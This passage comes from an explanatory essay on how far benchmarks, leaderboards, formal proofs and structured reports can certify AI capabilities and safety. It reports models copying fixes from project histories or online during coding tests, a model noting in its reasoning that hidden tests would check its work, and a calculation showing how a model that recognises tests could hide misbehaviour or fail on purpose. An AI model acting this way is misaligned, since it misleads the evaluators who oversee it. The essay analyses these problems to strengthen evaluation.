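- Developers may still test several variants privately, and only they receive the results.
- If a score rests on votes from before the model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.
- A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

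The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. The current version no longer mentions this option.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three, but the current rules require neither. As with the best of *k* samples, a reader who doesn't know how many variants the developer tried can't correct for the selection of the best one. New votes reduce the benefit from luck, but if Arena adds them to the old ones, it takes as many new votes as old to halve that benefit.

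### Two scores for the same model

A model's test score can depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives the model each task and carries out its replies, even when everyone knows which model took the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must learn without instructions. Its score compares the model's performance with that of human players, including how many actions each needed.

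In September 2026, the organisation behind the test published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower score came from its Standard harness, under which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories. These are some of the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons:

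| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure is the best of six settings. This matters little for the Provider Adapter, where all six scores lie within about three points of each other, but the scores span 45 points under the Standard harness.

The 62.7% figure certifies how Astra performs under the same minimal interface as every other developer's model, so it is the one to use for comparing models. The 99.9% figure certifies what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is more useful to someone planning to use those features. Neither figure certifies general intelligence. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming this, and that the games have closed-ended rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

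Figures from different harnesses are easy to compare by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, a comparison TNW itself had published. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had already objected to that harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. This would make scores more relevant to its customers but also let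 each developer design part of its own test. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, with labels.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Labels like these are useful only if people publish them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same coding test. The two runs used different software around the model, but the reports didn't give enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

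The audit covered twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents on tasks with several steps, and four are older, *static* ones in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. Papers were expected to disclose the benchmark's version, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the reasons for failures, and the auditor scored each of these 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully the paper disclosed it. The harness score did not apply to the static benchmarks.

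The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none identified the software environment precisely enough for someone else to recreate it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures imply that the agent average would have been slightly lower without the harness score, at about 0.36, although they suggest that this score pulled the average down.

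Every score of zero came from an omission, and the audit found no false statements. That suggests a form with required fields would help. But the evidence is limited, because one person scored everything in a single pass and several scores were borderline. The audit also covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the scores developers now publish on them.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a form that the test software fills in after each run. The form records how many attempts the model made at each task, but not how many other models or complete runs the developer tried first. A developer could therefore publish the best of 27 models with every field filled in truthfully. The program that checks the form would also accept an absurd temperature setting of 999, because it checks only that the entry is a number.

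A tester can avoid relying on developers' disclosures by running the models itself. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes doing this on a coding benchmark, using the same setup for every model.

### Guessing from the options

Many benchmarks offer a few possible answers to each question so that a program can grade the responses instantly. But a model that can't work out the answer to a four-option question will still get it right a quarter of the time by picking at random. If it can answer half the questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores 62.5%, and one in five of its correct answers is due to chance, compared with one in eleven when there are ten options.

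That calculation assumes that the options contain no clues to the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small AI model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge with four options per question, it got 39% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it got 41%, compared with 10%.

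MMLU-Pro's designers used an AI model to write the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options are easier to spot. If a model can answer half the questions without clues and gets 41% of the others from clues in the options, 29% of its correct answers come from clues. This is a pessimistic case, because the researchers trained their model to find such clues. Without that training, the same model got only 23%, and a model that is shown the question may not use the clues at all.

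Removing the clues is difficult. Researchers made GoldenSwag by removing questions with problems like this from an older test, HellaSwag. The trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options instead. The model answers in its own words, and a second AI model judges whether its answer matches the correct one, a method they call *answer matching*. They compared several methods on mathematics problems for which a separate program could establish whether a free answer was right. Their measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for what chance would produce:

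| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model chooses from the options | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Free answer, large AI judge without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Free answer, small AI judge with the correct answer | 0.97 |

When the model chose from the options, 85% of the grading errors were false passes. Judging each option separately gave nearly the right total, about 50% compared with 52% for answer matching, but often gave the model credit for the wrong questions. A method can therefore estimate a model's overall ability well without reliably showing whether it can solve a particular problem.

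Free-form answers strengthen the certificate here, even though they allow far more messages, because almost all the added messages are wrong and the model has no access to the answer key. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores dropped by more than 20% across models when the researchers removed the answer options, and some models changed rank. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may differ for current ones.

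Answer matching works best when a question has a single correct answer, and many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options. Filtering these out removed more than half of the questions and raised the share on science and technology. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the judge with a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with an AI judge.

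### Faulty graders and leaked answers

For coding tasks, the grader is usually a program that runs tests on the model's work. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real problems in open-source software without seeing the tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older OpenAI model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

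The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem's description. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so it rejected working solutions that lacked it. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. A model that solved every other problem but couldn't guess such details would score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

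The problems and their original fixes are also public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some of the problems. This doesn't show how many problems each model had memorised.

A leak makes a faulty test worse. When a test requires a detail that the problem description omits, it rejects a good solution from a model that has never seen the original fix but accepts one from a model that has memorised it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the test required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model correctly recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

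OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both groups closely examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed other broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

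If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only sound tasks can score at most 70%. Frontier models had reached 80.3%, so they must also have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the test. One reason is that some of the tests are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the main fault the engineers named most often.

Models can also look up the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix in those records or online in 63% of the tasks it passed, and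 its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked both routes.

According to those second-hand figures, Opus 4.8 looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points when it couldn't look them up. It could apparently pass most of those tests without looking up the fix, either by solving the problem or by remembering the fix.

### Hidden and refreshed questions

Keeping the questions secret makes leaks less likely. ARC-AGI-3 has public games for practice and less accessible ones for its official scores. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entrant in a competition on the same test found results on the public games to be a poor guide to the leaderboard. The public games may have leaked, or the hidden ones may simply be harder. Either way, a verifier should be wary of accepting a score on public questions in place of one on hidden questions.

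Secrecy also makes a faulty grader harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in the two coding benchmarks by comparing the descriptions, tests and original fixes. Outsiders can't do this with a hidden benchmark, so they may mistake a test that rejects good solutions for a difficult one. The tester could let independent reviewers see the questions, or publish each set after retiring it. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, though it says this takes a lot of resources.

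A tester can also keep replacing the questions. Arena does this easily because its users write new prompts every day. Developers can still learn what kind of prompt to expect, since Arena gives them conversations from their private tests. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts. Arena objects that an AI judge grades that set, so the gain may not carry over to votes from real users.

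New questions also make it harder to compare models tested at different times. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 contests between four models, in which one kind of task dominated the first half and another kind dominated the second. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four, because the retired model's score didn't reflect the newer tasks. A tester that changes the questions therefore needs to retest older models, or at least repeat some old questions.

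A model can recognise a test and change its behaviour even when the questions are new. While working on one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior", and planned its solution accordingly. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and it may do little harm in a coding test.

Whether a model can recognise a test matters more when the test is meant to certify how the model will behave in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of a certain kind of request, and a tester accepts the model only if it behaves well on all 50 test requests. The chance of a false acceptance is about 1 in 70,000. If the model recognises 90% of the requests as tests and behaves well on those, the chance rises to 36%. With 200 requests it falls to about 2%, but if the model recognises every one, no number of requests will expose the misbehaviour. A model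 that recognises a test can also hide an ability by failing on purpose. Test requests that closely resemble real ones should make it harder for a model to do either, and a tester could draw them from actual users' conversations, with their permission.

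## What can be certified when claims must be made in a formal language?

A model that behaves well on 50 test requests may still misbehave on the next one. A mathematical proof can cover every case. A computer can check a proof written in a *formal language*, where every symbol has a fixed meaning, so the verifier can accept the result without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

### How a proof checker works

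The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards would pass a test of the first forty values, but it fails at n = 40, where the total is 41 × 41. Three steps prove the claim that n² + n is always even: the sum equals n × (n + 1), one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and any multiple of an even number is even.

A proof checker receives the claim as a formal statement and the proof as a list of small steps. It also has a short list of axioms and rules, such as "from A and 'if A then B', conclude B". It accepts the proof only if every step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by one of the rules, and the last step is the claim.

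Suppose the axioms are true and the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. Any attempted proof of a false claim ends with a false step, so it has a first false step. That step can't be an axiom, and it can't follow from the true steps before it, so the checker rejects the proof.

This argument works for a proof of any length by any author. A sound checker doesn't get weaker when an author can choose among more proofs, unlike the buyer's test, which got weaker when the seller could choose among more failure-prediction rules.

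The verifier still has to trust the axioms and the checker itself. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, a relatively small program called the kernel checks the proofs, and a bug in it could let a false claim through. According to its description on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, one project has a library that "even adversarial" contributors can't poison, because the kernel rechecks everything they add. The recheck does seem to keep out false theorems, but a contributor could still give a true theorem a misleading name.

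### Why length isn't the problem with prose

In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Readers took him to mean that GPT-5 had produced new proofs, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, said that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

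Weil's one-sentence claim caused more trouble than a Lean proof, which can run to many thousands of lines, because "found" could mean "discovered" or "looked up", and "open" could mean "unsolved" or "unknown to Bloom". Without a longer explanation, a reader who accepts a sentence like that doesn't know which claim they have accepted.

### Completeness, soundness and short messages

Computer scientists also study proofs that take the form of a conversation. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks questions, often chosen with secret coin tosses, and a prover answers them. The verifier has limited computing time but the prover may have any amount. For a claim x, the usual requirements are:

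- *completeness*: if x is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least ⅔;
- *soundness*: if x is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above ⅓.

Repeating the conversation reduces both kinds of error as far as the verifier likes. A formal proof on paper is the special case with one message, where the verifier accepts a true claim with probability 1 and a false claim with probability 0.

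A conversation can sometimes prove a lot with very few bits from the prover. Suppose an engineer claims that two pumps sound different, but the buyer can't hear the difference. The buyer puts both pumps behind a screen, tosses a coin to decide which to run, and asks the engineer which one is running. They repeat this 20 times, so the engineer sends only 20 bits. An engineer who can hear a difference is always right. If the pumps sound identical, the engineer is right half the time, so the chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million.

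Some claims seem to need longer messages. Suppose a prover wants to show that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. It can list a colour for each region, which takes more bits for a larger map. In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Oded Goldreich, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson give evidence that the prover could not convince a verifier with far fewer bits, even through a back-and-forth conversation.

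The reason is easiest to see when the verifier asks one question, the prover replies with b bits, and true claims always pass. If the claim is false, every prover must fail sometimes. So there is a question for which the verifier would reject each of the 2ᵇ possible replies under some coin tosses consistent with that question. A table listing the question and one such set of tosses for each reply proves the claim false, because if the claim were true, an honest reply would pass whatever the tosses were.

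If ten bits were always enough to prove that a map can be coloured, then every map that can't be coloured could be proved uncolourable by a table of at most 1,024 rows, one for each possible message. The table would stay manageable even if the number of bits grew with the logarithm of the map's size. Most computer scientists doubt that every uncolourable map has a proof that short.

Goldreich and colleagues extend the argument to longer conversations and to systems in which honest provers sometimes fail. They show that if a prover can establish a claim with b bits, another prover can establish in a fixed number of rounds that such a claim is false, using resources that grow exponentially only in b. The result makes it unlikely that very short messages could prove everything that ordinary written proofs can, but doesn't rule this out.

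A verifier can get around the limit by accepting weaker soundness. In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to use cryptography to replace a long proof with a short exchange, but a prover with enough computing power to break the cryptography could cheat.

A limit on message length can exclude true claims whose proofs are too long, but a sound checker stays sound however long the message is. This suggests that a verifier should restrict what the symbols can mean and let the message be as long as the proof requires.

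### Code that arrives with a proof

George Necula applied this idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) so that a computer could run a program from an untrusted author. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the author sends the code with a proof that the program obeys the policy.

Suppose a pump's controller stores n pressure readings in positions 0 to n − 1, and a customer wants to install a program that adds them up. The policy allows the program to read position i only if 0 ≤ i < n, because other positions may hold passwords or control settings. The program sets i to 0. While i < n, it reads position i, adds the reading to a total and increases i by 1.

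The author supplies a fact that should hold at the start of every pass, here that i ≥ 0. The controller then works out for itself what the author has to prove:

1. 0 ≥ 0, so the fact holds at the start.
2. If i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so the policy allows the read.
3. If i ≥ 0 and i < n, then i + 1 ≥ 0, so the fact still holds on the next pass.

All three are true and easy to prove. If the author had written "as long as i ≤ n" by mistake, the second statement would be "if i ≥ 0 and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i = n. No proof of it would exist, so the controller would reject the program. An ordinary test might have missed the mistake, since reading one position too many often has no visible effect.

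The controller derives these statements from the program it received, not from the author's description of it. If someone alters the program in transit, the controller derives new statements from the altered version, and the old proof either fails or shows that the altered program is still safe to run. But the certificate shows only that the program follows the published policy. A program that subtracted every second reading would also pass, because the policy has no rule about the total.

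### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased AI model. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announces Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises to add more.

Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company also warned that results without a formal check might contain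 errors.

The warning proved correct within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. A proof checker catches this sort of mistake, provided the formal proof contains the same step. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

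Outside checking had only just begun. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant, and only one was formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. A checker can accept a proof that no human can follow, so formal verification matters most for papers like that one.

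OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only some of the results. Publishing only the best of many benchmark scores inflates the reported score, but choosing among formally verified proofs doesn't make any of the chosen theorems less likely to be true. The unformalised manuscripts don't have this protection. If the model produced 3,000 wrong proofs and a fallible reviewer accepted 1% of them, 30 wrong proofs would be among the published results.

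Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, outsiders cannot check the company's claim.

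### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The most serious objection to formal proofs is that the formal statement may not mean what its readers think. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, produced a correct Lean proof for number 124 on Bloom's list of Erdős problems, but it proved an easier version than the one that interested specialists.

The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of different powers of a few bases. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers include 3, 9 and 27, 4, 16 and 64, and 7 and 49. The version that Aristotle proved also allows each base's zeroth power, which is 1, so the available numbers start 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Each is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, and by a known theorem, sums from such a list reach every positive whole number.

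The harder version excludes the smallest powers. Without the three 1s, the list starts with 3 and the argument fails at once. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Lean couldn't have detected the omission, because the easier statement is also meaningful.

Translation into Lean can introduce similar mistakes. Reservoir's page for *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems written in Lean, asks contributors to report and fix statements that don't match their sources. An author who controls both the statement and the proof could also replace the statement with one that is easier to prove. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about Lean projects, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using software to check that the proofs establish exactly those statements. The software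 should also reject added axioms and uses of `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a proof.

Checking the statements is usually much less work than checking the proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI had released ten earlier results with Lean proofs in a 249-page document. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader checking the translation had to read only twelve formal statements. The reader also needs to understand the definitions those statements use. A proof checker can't detect whether a true theorem is new or whether its sources are properly cited. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

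### When the paper and the formal proof differ

A valid Lean proof also does not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof that Lean accepted, even though the argument it had been given was wrong.

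They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can "blow up", meaning a smooth flow can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds an equation's solution and the solution's first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean statements need the first m + 5, so they are weaker. The Lean version of a pressure bound elsewhere in the paper uses a different argument and reaches a different result.

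Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether blow-up can occur, as long as the final theorem is stated correctly. A mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's m + 4 bound has to check that step by hand.

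Bastounis and colleagues explain why such mismatches are likely. If the only requirement is that Lean accepts the proof, an AI system can keep revising it until it passes, and it isn't rewarded for following the original argument. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. That result concerns the worst possible texts. A specialist can still compare one theorem with its Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues compared several steps themselves, with some help from ChatGPT.

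### How far formal claims reach

Formal proofs already work for some important software. *Hidden Theorems* (2026) mentions compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, and microkernels, the small programs at the core of some operating systems. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found faults in the core translation stages of every compiler except CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct.

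They did find a fault in CompCert's formal description of one processor. The processor allowed only 16 bits for a certain number in an instruction, but the description set no limit on its size. CompCert therefore produced an instruction that the processor couldn't use. Another program caught the mistake, but CompCert's proof could not have, because the description it relied on left out the limit.

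Physical systems add many more facts that the description can get wrong. Suppose a pump's casing can withstand 9 bar of pressure, and the controller opens a relief valve when the gauge reads 8 bar. The gauge is accurate to within 0.2 bar, pressure rises by at most 5 bar per second, and the valve takes at most 0.1 seconds to open. The pressure then peaks at no more than

8 + 0.2 + (5 × 0.1) = 8.7 bar,

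and a formal proof can establish that the casing holds. If rust later slows the valve to 0.3 seconds, the peak could be 9.7 bar and the casing might burst. The proof would still pass the checker, because it shows only that the casing holds if the valve opens in time. Somebody has to inspect the valve.

"This pump is safe" is a larger claim still, since it may cover electric shocks, leaks and injuries to children's fingers. Engineers can often list such hazards for a familiar machine and agree on a limit for each, but no agreed list exists for a general-purpose AI system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. This could work for a robot arm that must stay out of a marked area,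 but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that must never help anyone build a weapon.

A formal version of the chatbot's rule would need to define "help" in a way that separates a chemistry lesson from instructions, and the definition might depend on what the reader already knows and plans to do. A developer might instead prove that the chatbot never outputs any word on a fixed list. A checker could verify that proof, but the chatbot could still give the same instructions in other words. Calling the property "safe" in the formal statement wouldn't help, for the same reason that a fixed format for the field "safe: yes" in an agent's report doesn't settle what "safe" means.

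Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by proving things about the software around the model. For example, they could prove that an AI agent's file system rejects every attempt to write outside one folder. That proof needs no theory of how the model works, and it holds whatever the model outputs. It wouldn't cover harmful advice that the agent writes inside the folder for a person to read.

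## What does a restricted format cost an honest agent, and can formats be combined?

An honest agent sometimes knows something that the permitted format can't express. The seller who noticed that the pressure gauge had drifted couldn't report it in the buyer's table, which had no row for it. Similarly, a proof about an AI agent's file system has no place for a warning about the advice in the files. A restricted format can also make different cases look the same, and it can make an AI model's answers less accurate.

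### Facts that have no field

Hospitals in the German Stroke Registry report what happens to patients after doctors try to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. They fill in fixed fields for common complications at four stages, from the procedure to 90 days later, and can describe anything else in free text. Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Complications*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to sort the 9,146 informative free-text entries. The model's F1 score was 96.5% on 300 entries that two clinicians had also labelled.

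The free text contained 7,546 complications that had no field of their own, counting each complication once per patient and stage. It also contained 1,345 that hospitals could have entered in an existing field but didn't, compared with 6,867 that they did enter in one.

The most common complications without a field in the registry were pneumonia, urinary tract infections and delirium. Pneumonia often follows a stroke, so the registry could reasonably add a field for it, and its designers can read the free text to see which other fields they need. Rare events will probably always need the free text. Although there were many extra facts, they improved predictions of death only slightly, and hardly at all once the researchers included a score of the patient's condition on leaving hospital.

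When someone picks the wrong code, the prose beside it can reveal the mistake. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines incident reports held by US regulators. Two of the reports were coded as deaths, but according to their descriptions, neither death was related to the device. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* covers incidents with injected medicines. Reviewers reclassified some reports from "no harm" to harmful, and these tended to have longer, more detailed narratives than those that stayed as "no harm". Some of the short reports may also have concerned harmful incidents but lacked the detail to show it.

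Fields can also affect what people think to mention. In *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, staff repeatedly completed the compulsory fields on documentation, transfers and monitoring, but described communication problems linked to hierarchy or language barriers less consistently.

Free text also leaves out information. *Assessing the completeness of coded and narrative data* covers Australian emergency records of fitness injuries. About 65% of cases had at least one uninformative coded field, but fewer than 5% had a narrative with every detail the researchers wanted. *Structured reporting enhances diagnostic quality in periapical dental radiographs* found that 91% of free-form reports on dental X-rays lacked essential information, while 96% of structured ones were complete. Both kinds of report nearly always contained enough information to decide on treatment, so many of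 the omissions may not have affected patients.

### Unlike cases under one rule

Suppose two factories each pay £10,000 for the same pump, which will last ten years in the factory that pumps clean water but only two in the one that pumps gritty water. If an accounting rule makes every firm spread the cost over five years, both report an expense of £2,000 a year, and an investor can't tell them apart. If each manager chooses the period, honest managers will report £1,000 and £5,000. But the manager with the gritty water could claim ten years and add £4,000 to this year's profit.

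In *Discretion vs Uniformity*, Dye and Verrecchia (1995) study how much discretion accounting rules should allow. Their model has two conflicts of interest, between a firm's shareholders and its manager, and between current shareholders and potential buyers of their shares. More discretion eases the first conflict. When both are present, more discretion can do harm if the parts of earnings other than expenses contain measurement errors.

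They prove that more discretion is beneficial if at least one of two conditions holds: outsiders can see the manager's contract, or the accounts measure those other parts of earnings without error. The first condition is intuitive, because an investor who knows how a firm pays its manager can work out which way the manager will want to bias the figures. The second means that the effect of a rule about pumps depends on how accurate the rest of the accounts are.

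### Do fixed formats make AI models less accurate?

If an AI model reasons less well when it has to fill in a form, an honest agent may make a false report that it would have avoided in prose. Most experiments on this use JSON, a format that stores data in named fields. A developer can request JSON in the prompt or enforce it with *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any text that would break the format.

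Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict formats generally lowered models' scores on reasoning tasks but sometimes raised them on classification. Some of the loss occurred because the answer came before the reasoning. On one task, GPT-3.5 always used this order in JSON mode, so it answered without working anything out first. Claude 3 Haiku's score on school maths problems fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the fields, but 60% of its JSON responses on that test were malformed, which may explain part of the fall.

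Later studies disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it is what lowers performance. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models. Among the six that anyone can download, requesting a format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing from the request and often improved. But enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points, though enforcing JSON did no harm.

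*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in three models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement can't do harm if the prompt and the required format stay the same. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and has a 60% chance of writing the correct answer, a 25% chance of writing a wrong one in the right format, and a 15% chance of breaking the format. Blocking the last group raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.6/0.85, or about 71%. For an answer written in T steps, the general formula is

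chance with enforcement = chance without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where Z₁ is the probability that the model's first step, left to itself, would be one the format permits, and so on along the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the chance of a correct answer can't fall.

The proof assumes that the reasoning is already fixed and that the format permits the correct answer. It also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives the example of a model that would write "89,000" where the format allows only digits. If the software blocks the comma, the model might write "890000" instead. Nguyen and colleagues would not count this as a loss, because "89,000" was already unusable. But a human reader would have understood "89,000" and been misled by "890000".

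In their experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, enforcing a format generally worked as well as requesting it, or better. The most consistent gains came from excluding impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters.

How much accuracy a restricted format takes away may also depend on how hard the task is for the model. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models difficult maths problems and a long JSON form to fill in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with the form, largely because it ran out of space, but a prose prompt asking for the same details lowered its score by only eight points. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a net loss of only seven answers out of 133.

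Letting the model reason before it fills in the form seems to be the best-supported remedy. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss in Fan's experiments, and Lee and colleagues also found that it recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Prove What You Can* (2026) puts a free-text reasoning field before each structured verdict, with no apparent loss of accuracy.

Even with these remedies, a well-formed report can still be false. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested AI agents that take orders. With the format enforced, every order from the small model Gemma-2-2B was correctly formatted, but only 2% had the right content.

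### Does detail count as evidence?

One argument for prose is that a detailed account gives a checker more to contradict. Suppose each invented detail has a 10% chance of conflicting with something the buyer can look up. A seller's chance of being caught then rises from 10% with one invented detail to about 65% with ten independent ones. An honest seller who misremembers one detail in a hundred also has about a 10% chance of getting at least one of ten details wrong, so the buyer shouldn't treat every error as proof of lying.

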